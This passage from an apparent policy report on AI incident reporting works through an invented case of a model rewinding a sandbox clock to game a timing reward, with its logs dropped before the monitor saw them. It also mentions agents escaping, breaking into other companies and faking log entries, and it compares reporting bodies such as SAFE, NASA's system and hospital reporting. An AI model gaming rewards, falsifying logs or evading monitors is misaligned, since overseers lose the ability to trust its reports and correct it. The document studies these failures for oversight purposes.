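| Reward and grader | Reward for correct output and short run time, with no lower limit on the time. The grader could not see the model's reasoning. |
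| Instructions and scope | "Make this program faster without changing its output." The written plan allowed changes only to the program's own files. |
| Tools and permissions | A command line with administrator rights, which the task did not require. No internet access. |
| Monitoring | An automated monitor read every log it received. The log collector discarded entries dated more than 24 hours in the past. |
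| Detection | March 12, when an engineer saw negative run times on a chart. The earliest known case was on March 3. The monitor raised no alarm. |
| Comparable runs | 52,000 timed tasks from step 9,001 to step 14,200, with 312 clock changes: 2 in the first 20,000 runs, 70 in the next 20,000 and 240 in the last 12,000 |
| Evidence | Logs show 271 of the changes. The other 41 runs have incomplete logs, but the grader recorded run times below minus 24 hours. |
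| Harm | None known outside the training run |
| Causes | System: the reward had no lower limit. Context: the agent had unnecessary permissions. Cognitive: the model reduced the measured time instead of speeding up the program. |
| Unknown | Whether the model ever changed the clock in order to avoid the monitor |
| Changes | The developer moved the timer outside the sandbox, removed the administrator rights, made the collector use the time of arrival, and restarted training from step 9,000. The model made no attempt to change the clock in the next 3,000 timed runs. |

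A news summary might report that an AI model had rewound a clock to cheat and then hidden from its safety monitor. Readers would reasonably suspect deliberate concealment. The record offers a simpler explanation, because the reward encouraged ever larger clock changes and the largest ones happened to make the collector discard the logs. It does not rule out concealment, but it gives another laboratory several things to check whichever explanation is right:

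- whether any of its own timers run inside the sandbox
- whether its past rewards include impossible values, such as a run time below zero
- whether its log collector silently discards an entry with an old date

The last check would help even a laboratory that has never trained a model to write faster programs.

The breakdown of runs is also informative, because the overall rate doesn't show that the behaviour became more common. The model changed the clock in 0.6% of all runs, but the rate rose from 0.01% in the first group of runs to 2% in the last. One would expect this rise if training was strengthening the behaviour, and it suggests that the developer was right to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

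The 3,000 clean runs after the repair are weak evidence that it worked. At ten timed runs per step, they take the model only to step 9,300, and the first known case in the original training came at step 9,400. The model might have produced the same result without the repair. Ruling out the early rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. A check after step 13,000, where the old rate was 2%, would need far fewer. If the repair had failed and the rate had risen as before, the chance of 150 clean runs in a row there would be about 5%.

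Officials might not collect this kind of record. The slides for NIST's workshop list reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in an unintended way, as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and flattery. But NIST's planned guidance on misuse and malfunction would focus on incidents that involve harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so the clock case would probably not qualify.

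### When the evidence is missing or wrong

Investigators may be unable to make a model repeat what it did. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different actions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version and the settings that affect this randomness, as long as they are not sensitive. Even with these details, a web page or outside service may have changed since the event. Longpre and colleagues write that a flaw in an online product may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has fixed it.

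A failed attempt to reproduce a rare event is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen. In the invented case, 100 runs of an early checkpoint would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one clock change, compared with about 87% for a late checkpoint. The developer should keep a copy of the late checkpoint under strict access controls so that investigators can try to reproduce the event, even though it has good reason never to use that copy for anything else.

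Developers may also delete logs before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that developers similarly keep incident evidence for a standard period, and extend that period when something needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer when agents have riskier tools or tasks.

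A thirty-day limit on keeping logs would be far too short for research. Under that limit, the evidence of Anthropic's January 2026 break-in would have been deleted months before the company found it. Keeping evaluation logs for a year would have covered that delay. It should also raise fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations, because most test tasks are fictional. However, logs from an agent that has escaped may contain real people's data.

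A log that survives may be false, like the entries that OpenAI's agents faked. The best protection is a second log from a system that the agent cannot control, such as the network gateway. If the transcript shows no connection but the gateway recorded one, something is wrong with the transcript. A developer can also save a digital fingerprint of each log file on another machine, which reveals later changes to the file but not entries that were false when the agent wrote them. The record should therefore state who or what could write to each log.

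The model's own explanation needs similar caution. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An explanation given afterwards may be even less reliable, since the model may no longer have access to its earlier work and may produce whatever account seems plausible. Suppose the clock-changing model writes during a run that a lower time will earn a higher score. A week later, when an engineer questions it, the model says it was correcting a clock that was wrong. The record should quote both statements with their dates and keep them separate from the logged actions and the investigators' conclusion.

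Some facts will become known only after the first report. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate what reporters can't determine at the time. With or without such an agency, each later version of a record should show what changed. If in April the developer finds 50 more clock changes, anyone who relied on the March figures will need to know.

### What to withhold, and from whom

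Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should report from what it should keep for investigators. For example, a report can contain redacted logs while the developer keeps the full logs and provides them on request. If the material is too sensitive to send, investigators can examine it at the developer's offices. The same approach can produce three versions of a record, each less detailed than the last.

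| Detail | Full version, for investigators | Restricted version, for safety staff elsewhere | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact file and step | About 70% of the way through reinforcement learning | During training |
| People involved | Names | Job roles | Job roles |
| Reward | Complete grader code | How the grader measured time and why negative values earned more | Same as the restricted version |
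| Missing logs | Product, version, settings and the surviving logs | Product, version and a way to test for the flaw | "Some logs did not reach the monitor" until a repair is available, then the reason |
| Number of runs | A list of all 52,000 | Counts for each part of training | Rise from 0.01% to 2% |
| Transcripts | All that survive | A few redacted excerpts | A summary in ordinary prose |
| Changes afterwards | Code and test results | Description and test results | Description and test results |

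Trade secrets justify some of these cuts. The exact number of training steps could help a competitor estimate the developer's methods or costs, and another safety team can still learn from "about 70%" that the problem arose late. But competitors would gain little from knowing that a timer was in the wrong place, and without this detail the public version would be almost useless to engineers. A developer should have to justify each omission separately, to prevent it from withholding a whole account, as Tesla did with its crash narratives.

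Personal data is usually easier to remove. Other laboratories need to know that an engineer noticed the negative run times on a chart, but not the engineer's name. Tool outputs need closer checking because an agent that got into a real company's database may have copied customers' details into its transcript. Some material should be left out of every version. FLARE-AI blocks reports that involve child sexual abuse material and directs people to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be illegal.

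The log collector is a harder case because the detail that other laboratories most need would also help an attacker who had broken into a company to backdate log entries and avoid its monitor. The restricted version should therefore go out quickly to organisations that use the same product, and the public explanation should follow once a repair is available. The record needs a planned date for publishing that explanation, or it may never be published. The record should also state what is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which reports are urgent, but of the 12 forms, only those of Google and CERT (a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities) have a field for it.

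Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for attackers. By default, their software does not store reports on a central server. Reporters can download a report and choose who receives it. A shared database can't work entirely this way, because people need to search it. But it could store the summary and the remedy centrally, and leave instructions for exploiting the flaw with the developer until a repair is available.

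Public transcripts are also a problem because developers train models on text from the internet. A transcript of the clock incident would show a future model how to fool a timer, and that the monitor missed the trick. One transcript may well have a negligible effect among all the text in a training set, though it's hard to know. Thousands of transcripts of successful tricks would be a greater concern. An agent with internet access could also look up transcripts during a task, without having been trained on them, and OpenAI's agents did search online for help with their tests.

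Publishing prose summaries instead of transcripts reduces this risk, though a model could still learn the basic trick from a summary. Developers can also put a distinctive string in each published transcript so that other developers can filter the transcript out of their training data. This fails if the other developers don't look for the string, or if somebody copies the text without it.

A better test of what can be public is whether the fix depends on secrecy. A timer outside the sandbox still works even if the model has read all about the incident, so there is little reason to keep that fix secret. If the developer had instead left the timer where it was and added a hidden check for clock changes, publishing the details of the check would make it easier to evade, so those details would belong in the restricted version.

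All three versions should have the same record number, so that corrections reach everyone and nobody counts one event three times. Readers can also use the number to respond. In its slides for the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as going in two or more directions. An engineer elsewhere might read the public version of the clock record, find negative run times in an old experiment, and request the restricted version. If the same log collector caused them, the engineer can add the second case to the record.

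## Who should report, and who should hold the reports?

Only the developer could have reported the rewound clock, because nobody else had the training logs. Explaining the attack on Hugging Face, however, required evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. A database that takes reports only from developers will miss what outsiders know, though outsiders see almost nothing of what happens on a developer's servers.

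### What each reporter can see

| Reporter | Can usually see | Usually cannot see | Risks in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, instructions, reasoning, training history | Damage inside other people's systems | Lawsuits, penalties, bad publicity |
| Employee | Early warnings, and decisions to keep quiet | Other teams' work | Job, shares, claims for breach of confidence |
| Outside evaluator | Its own tests, sometimes of several developers' models | How training produced the behaviour | Future contracts, blame for its own mistakes |
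| Affected third party | Its own logs and losses | Which model was responsible, and why | Exposing weak security |
| Government tester | Several developers' models in the same test | Most training and internal use | Access that developers grant voluntarily |
| University group | Its own experiments, including the insides of open models | The insides of closed models | Legal threats, loss of accounts |
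| User of an open model | What the model did on the user's machines | How the developer trained it | Liability for the user's own mistakes |

Developers have most of the evidence and face most of the legal risk. California sued OpenAI after the summer's disclosures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If any of the 80 became known through OpenAI's voluntary reports, other developers' lawyers will probably advise publishing less.

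A developer can also misread its own evidence. A reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a column on AI incident reporting, describes an escape by ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training. A cloud firewall caught the escape, but the training team at first assumed it was a conventional security problem. The team identified its own agent as the source only after matching the firewall's times with the training records. According to the comment, the episode appeared as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press overlooked it for months.

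An employee may know about an event that the company has decided not to disclose, such as OpenAI's agents hijacking the German wiki. California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. It forbids frontier developers from punishing them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed that a colleague had reversed the sign of a reward would not qualify.

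That engineer probably wouldn't want a whistleblower channel anyway. People use these channels to accuse an employer of wrongdoing, so it makes sense for an enforcement authority to receive the complaint. Someone who has found a bug that others could learn from needs a way to report it without accusing anyone.

Outside evaluators can notice a fault that several developers share. Irregular, for example, traced its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, but it had helped to set up the tests and so has a stake in how the cause is explained. Researchers who test a model without a contract have less protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the absence of legal protections for third-party evaluators among the obstacles to fixing flaws. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues warn in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that such researchers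 may lose their accounts or be sued.

Researchers who accept the risk may still not know where to send a report. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, developers often have several inboxes for different kinds of report, and telling one developer about a flaw doesn't alert the others. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) therefore end up on social media.

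Affected companies can sometimes report an incident before the developer knows of a problem, as Hugging Face did. But relying on victims would be a mistake, since neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute could more easily report the 19 unauthorised actions it found, because they took place in its own tests and it had the transcripts.

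### Incidents outside the largest developers

Laws such as New York's RAISE Act cover a handful of companies that train the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this leaves out much of the danger, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of what an agent can do with it. They would judge risk by the agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. In their main example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices.

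The AI Incident Database would probably file that demonstration as an issue, since it harmed nobody. If the worm had escaped from the university's network, there would have been an incident, but none of the large developers' monitoring systems would have detected it. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Suppose a small software firm downloads an open model, trains it further on medical paperwork, and tests it as an agent on rented servers. During the test, the agent sends invented prescriptions to a real pharmacy. The evidence is then in four places:

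- The model's original developer knows how it trained the model, but has no record of the test.
- The software firm has the agent's instructions and transcripts, and knows what extra training it gave the model.
- The cloud company can see that a server contacted the pharmacy, but not why.
- The pharmacy has the prescriptions and a phone number that nobody answers.

The software firm should file the main report, because it has the best evidence and can stop the agent. But it may have six employees and no safety team, and it gains little from filing. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. The cloud company could help by saving its network logs when the pharmacy complains, even if it cannot explain them.

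The memo also warns that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. This matters more for small users than for large developers, because a firm without good logs may have to ask the agent what it did and would have little to check the answer against.

Matias and Zhang are right that the RAISE Act gives the state little information about open models and agents. But requiring everyone who runs them to report would be a much larger step, and it could make the few serious cases hard to find among reports of failed software tests. A simple voluntary form for small users, with reports compulsory only when outsiders are harmed, would avoid most of this problem.

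### How NASA's reporting system works

Many proposals for AI borrow from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to act as a third party. According to a passage quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would "discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system.

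Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID column and holds a commercial pilot's licence, once filed a report himself. While he was flying in California, a controller told him to remain clear of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. He believed he had clearance to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. Nothing else happened, but the same misunderstanding could have put another pilot in front of an airliner.

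**Filing.** A pilot in this position describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA. The FAA's current circular on the programme (2021) also addresses controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who reports a safety problem. A person who wants protection from penalties generally has ten days to file. NASA stamps the date on the part of the form with the person's name and returns it as proof.

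A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and keeps the details that matter, according to *CALLBACK*, the bulletin of NASA's reporting system. In Accascina's case, the analyst could delete his name and the aircraft's registration but would keep the overlapping radio calls. People should not report accidents or crimes to the system, and NASA forwards any such report to the responsible agency with the name still attached.

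**Limited immunity.** The reporter has two protections. A federal regulation bars the use of the report in disciplinary action, again except for accidents and crimes, as FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains. The FAA might still learn of the violation from another source, such as the controller's radar. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions, which Rotor & Wing International and NASA describe:

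- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot filed the report in time.

Specialists in each branch of aviation study the reports and write up hazards and lessons. If a report points to a danger, NASA alerts the organisation with the authority to fix it, but cannot make that organisation act. NASA has issued more than 8,150 of these alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280.

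The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025). As with incident catalogues, the total does not measure danger. The article also describes a fall in reports to a different voluntary programme, whose managers could not tell whether flying had become safer or people had stopped filing.

### What AI laboratories lack

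Removing names keeps aviation reports anonymous because so many people fly similar aircraft through the same airspace. A report that a pilot misheard a controller in California could have come from thousands of people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If a report described a thousand agents passing notes through a package service, anyone who followed the news would know whose agents they were. Analysts could delete enough detail to hide the company, but the report would then probably be too vague to learn from.

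The FAA can also encourage pilots to report by waiving penalties, because it has the power to take away their licences. No US agency licenses AI developers, and they have no general federal duty to report incidents, so a federal agency has few penalties to waive. A developer is more likely to fear a lawsuit from a victim or a state attorney general. The waiver in NASA's system covers only FAA penalties, so it sets no precedent for protecting companies from such lawsuits.

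AI developers also have little reason to think that somebody else will report them first. The commenter under the CircleID column points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report. A pilot who stays silent may therefore be caught, which makes immunity more valuable. A developer whose agent quietly breaks into a small company may reasonably expect that nobody will notice.

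The ASRS waiver is also a poor match for AI developers because, according to Shackelford's *Changes to the aviation safety reporting program increase opportunities for mechanics*, it applies only to individuals. Airlines and repair stations use a separate FAA voluntary disclosure programme, in which a company that reports its own violation can avoid enforcement action, not just the penalty. That programme is a closer model for an AI developer, but the company reports directly to its regulator, without the independent intermediary that makes NASA's system attractive.

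The aviation model still has some use despite these differences. Engineers at an AI laboratory could still send reports to a neutral body without telling their managers, and analysts could still look for common causes. But it would be unwise to expect thousands of candid reports from a few companies just because thousands of pilots file them.

### The SAFE draft

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an attempt to build something similar for AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, formed on July 27, 2026, and published a draft of SAFE eight days later. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance.

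Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes and summarises the draft's terms. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft says that "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the member must still report it. Anthropic's models had that excuse in their fictional tests. The hijacking of the German wiki would almost certainly have had to be reported too, regardless of how important OpenAI considered it.

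The third trigger applies only once an operator suspects something, so it would never apply to a company that never looks at its agents' traffic. None of the three triggers covers the rewound clock or the reversed reward, because those errors stayed inside the laboratory. They might count as near misses, but the draft is mainly about security, and a reversed reward doesn't fit naturally into a security exchange.

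SAFE's members would preserve the prompts, the agent's recorded steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, another name for an agent's scaffolding, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that SAFE copies NASA's system. But accident investigators use flight recorders, while NASA's system, ASRS, excludes accidents and relies on personal accounts of events that mostly did no damage. A break-in at another company is closer to an accident, so SAFE would ask members to be candid about the kind of event for which aviation withdraws its protection from people who report.

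Press accounts of the deadlines seem to conflict because they describe different duties. Cybersecurity Dive gives 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, and four business days for reporting to the exchange. Axios gives the same four days, and adds that members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. The full schedule is therefore:

| Deadline | Duty |
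|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

If SAFE's reporting deadline is counted from when a company discovers an incident, OpenAI would have had until July 24 to report the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic until July 30 to report its first three break-ins. Even without such a rule, OpenAI went public three days before its deadline would have fallen, and Anthropic at about the time of its own. SAFE would have made more difference to incidents that a company recognised but did not disclose.

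Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would review the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and human operators. The exchange could then publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. A reusable test would improve on a bulletin because another laboratory could run it on its own agents the same day. A security director quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* expects near misses to be the most valuable material, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He adds that the usual channels for software flaws fit badly because there may be no patch to issue.

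SAFE's governing body would represent different parts of the industry, and no single company would control its findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The draft offers no safe harbour. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a TinyFish newsletter, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved for SAFE.

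An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. That is weak evidence, because the companies with the most to disclose were mostly absent. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members on October 9, although Microsoft and Mistral were, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

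The absent companies may also doubt the alliance's neutrality. It promotes open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that closed AI blocked essential forensic work during the Hugging Face incident. A developer of closed models might therefore hesitate to report its worst failures to the alliance.

SAFE was not accepting reports in early September. The home page of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a "Current Request for Comments" and linked to the draft, but had no form for filing an incident. There was no public sign that SAFE started accepting reports in the following weeks.

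### Four possible holders

Who holds a report affects what people are willing to put in it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It treats who receives a report, whether filing is compulsory, and whether the reporter stays anonymous as separate design choices. This separation is helpful for AI because a single institution need not do everything.

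A regulator can require reports, punish false ones and demand more evidence. NHTSA's penalties for Cruise show why these powers matter. But a company that expects punishment will tell its regulator only the minimum, and may not report near misses at all.

Sending reports to a non-regulatory agency, like NASA, removes some of that fear. NIST is the nearest US equivalent for AI, since it writes standards and does not fine anyone. It houses one of the two centres named in October's voluntary guidance. The other is at the NSA, an intelligence agency, and foreign developers may be reluctant to tell it about weaknesses in their systems. The agency also needs enough experts to understand the reports. According to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper relaying a report by The Information, people involved in a rival industry plan say that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may lack the skills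 and money to test the most advanced models. They have an interest in saying so, but they could be right.

An industry body already has the experts. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange protects senders by restricting what recipients may do with information, so it doesn't depend on hiding who sent it. That is probably more realistic than anonymity among six companies, but outsiders see neither the reports nor the results. The exchange also overlaps very little with SAFE. Of the Forum's six participants, only Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so a lesson that OpenAI shares through the Forum might never reach Hugging Face, or vice versa.

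Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could start work by early 2027. Prothom Alo reports that it would be independent of government and would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. The newspaper does not list handling incident reports among its functions, but a body that sets standards would have an obvious use for them. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis earlier suggested a model based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers. That authority can discipline its members and answers to a government regulator, so an AI body built on the same model would be much stronger than an ordinary trade association.

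An independent non-profit could take reports from anyone, including a university or a six-person company that no industry group would admit. The Responsible AI Collaborative already does this for public sources. But its database depends heavily on one editor, and a holder of confidential reports would need steadier funding, secure systems and lawyers. A non-profit's promise of secrecy is also weaker than NASA's, which has a federal regulation behind it. If a court ordered the non-profit to hand over its files, a contract with the reporter would usually not justify refusing.

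CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from people and groups with relevant knowledge, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. For research-stage incidents, a developer might have to tell a regulator about a break-in, an engineer could tell a non-regulatory agency about a faulty training reward, and the pharmacy with the invented prescriptions could use the public form.

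Reports from one route could also be used to check another. If the pharmacy complains and the software firm has filed nothing, somebody should ask the firm why. This works only if the holders can match reports of the same event, which NHTSA has found difficult even with car crashes. The holders also need rules on what they may share. Engineers would stop using a confidential channel if their reports turned up in a regulator's files, so it would be safer for the public and compulsory systems to send information to the confidential one and receive only lessons in return.

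### Confidential reports and public lessons

Accascina proposes in his CircleID column that reports should be confidential and lessons public by default. Any exception should be narrow, documented, temporary and open to review. The company involved could correct errors and point out real dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. He notes that NASA's database and bulletins are open to every pilot, including those who don't work for an airline. If SAFE's lessons stayed with its members, everyone else who trains or runs models would keep making the same mistakes.

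He would also involve international public bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations from the start. They would help to define categories and share lessons with countries that have no large AI companies, but they would not see confidential reports or have a veto. This would slow SAFE down a little, but he replies that the internet's naming system took about twenty years to gain the international legitimacy that its founders had left for later.

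His default suits near misses better than serious incidents. The public does not need to know which pilot misheard an instruction, since knowing would not change anyone's choice of airline. People have better reasons to want to know which AI company's agents keep breaking into other businesses, because they might use that company's products or live in a state that is deciding how to regulate it. Confidentiality also protects the company from competitors and critics, who are sometimes the only people willing to push for a fix.

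A database could reasonably publish the developer's name whenever someone outside the company is harmed, and withhold it from reports on failed attempts and internal mistakes. Developers would lose little, because victims can usually name them anyway. But the rule would give companies a reason to argue that an event harmed nobody, so someone other than the company would have to decide whether it did.

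### Safe harbour and liability

Supporters of safe harbour say that companies will not write honest reports if plaintiffs can quote them in court. GovAI wants to pilot such protection, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would restrict how the government may use the reports it receives. A framework for overseeing frontier AI, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its backstop is liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", which the Institute calls the hardest part to pin down. If a company could escape liability by filing a report, it would have less reason to prevent the harm.

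Much of this disagreement disappears if the law protects the report but not the conduct it describes. Suppose an agent deletes a small company's customer records during testing, and the developer's engineers write a frank analysis admitting that they ignored two alarms. A narrow safe harbour would keep that analysis out of court. The small company could still sue, obtain the original logs and question the engineers about the alarms under oath. A 2005 US federal law similarly protects the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but not the underlying medical records.

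The narrow version has drawbacks too. The victim may never learn that the engineers ignored the alarms, because nobody thinks to ask. A developer might also label every embarrassing document as part of its safety analysis. Courts would have to decide which documents really belong to that analysis, which would be slow and expensive.

Aviation's penalty waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, so it is not a precedent for broader protection. An AI equivalent would protect an engineer who reports a forgotten internet connection, but not a company that kept running an evaluation after it knew that agents were attacking strangers. SAFE could not create even this limited protection alone, because an industry group cannot bind courts or regulators. Its members could promise not to sue one another over what they share, but that would not stop victims outside the alliance from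 suing.

### Who should investigate

A developer knows its own systems best and can start work within minutes. But it also decides which questions to ask, and OpenAI's limits on METR's study of the Hugging Face attack show how much a developer can exclude. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire what it calls "deep access" to its models and systems. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

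Investigators who already know the systems would have a head start after an accident. But these agreements are for assessing safeguards, and OpenAI chose the assessors. An assessor that hopes to be invited back next year may hesitate to write something that would make that less likely. Having several assessors with different funders would reduce the problem, because a company would find it harder to drop all of them at once.

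A fully independent investigator can examine a regulator's own part in an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, is separate from the FAA, the aviation regulator. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB found that the design of the surrounding airspace posed an intolerable risk. The FAA is responsible for that airspace, so it would have been judging its own work if it had investigated alone.

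The board still relies on the companies involved. An aircraft's manufacturer sends engineers to help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. The same division of labor would work for AI. OpenAI's staff would need to explain how their package service worked, but someone outside the company would decide whether OpenAI should have resumed testing on July 7.

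Such an investigator would have to be selective. The NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 across all kinds of transport and issued 131 new safety recommendations, while NASA received about 132,000 aviation reports. A new AI board could not examine every blocked connection and would not need to. With about five frontier laboratories to cover, a small permanent team could probably investigate the few cases each year in which agents harmed outsiders or several safeguards failed at once.

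It would need a legal right to logs, checkpoints and witnesses, or it would be in METR's position again. Companies would resist this less if the findings could not be used against them in court. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so victims must prove their cases with other evidence.

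## Does reporting incidents make systems safer?

Showing that incident reporting makes a system safer requires evidence that reports led to changes and that those changes prevented accidents. Advocates of reporting usually start with aviation, because pilots file thousands of confidential reports a month and flying is very safe. But reporting systems also exist in much less safe settings. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) notes that US hospitals have used them widely since 1965, and cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable harm in 7% of stays.

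### Aviation and railways

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. This is a strong argument for sharing near misses, because United already had the information the TWA crew needed.

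The crash helped bring about NASA's confidential reporting system, but it also led the FAA to require alarms in large airliners that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Both changes came within about two years and applied across the country, so no group of airlines had only one of them. Simulators, crew training and accident investigation also improved over the following decades. Confidential reports led to particular repairs, but the fall in the accident rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reporting.

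Railways offer a better test, because only some US sites adopted confidential reporting at first. In the Federal Railroad Administration's programme, employees report close calls in confidence, and a team from unions, management and the agency looks for causes and proposes fixes. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) studied four pilot sites over 12 years. Derailments fell at three sites and injuries fell at one. Derailments involving human factors fell by 41% at one site, and derailments fell by 30% at another during periods of heavy use.

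These results are encouraging but not conclusive, since they come from only four sites. Employees may report more when managers are paying extra attention to safety, so the managers' other efforts could explain the fall in derailments. The agency that ran the programme also sponsored the evaluation and employed one of its five authors.

Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, looked at what railroads did with the reports. Only 15.5% of corrective actions were engineering changes, while 43.5% were administrative or organisational and 27.2% were symbolic, the safety engineering term for signs and warnings. A physical barrier works even when a tired driver would miss a sign. Railroads also had trouble carrying out and tracking their corrective actions. Confidentiality was a weakness at smaller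 railroads, as it would be among a handful of AI laboratories.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers how a large railroad carried out its own pilot, so it does not help settle whether reporting reduces accidents.

### How much harm hospitals capture

Patients' medical records describe many harmful events that nobody reported, so researchers can use them to check how much the reports miss. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimates that reporting systems had captured 14% of harmful events. Employees did not think they had to report another 61%, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that they usually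 reported but had missed this time. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites a Canadian study in which reports covered 15% of the incidents that researchers found in patients' charts.

The inspector general repeated the exercise in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, investigators asked 154 hospitals about 266 harmful events. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the investigators could not classify the other 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to have captured severe events than temporary harm.

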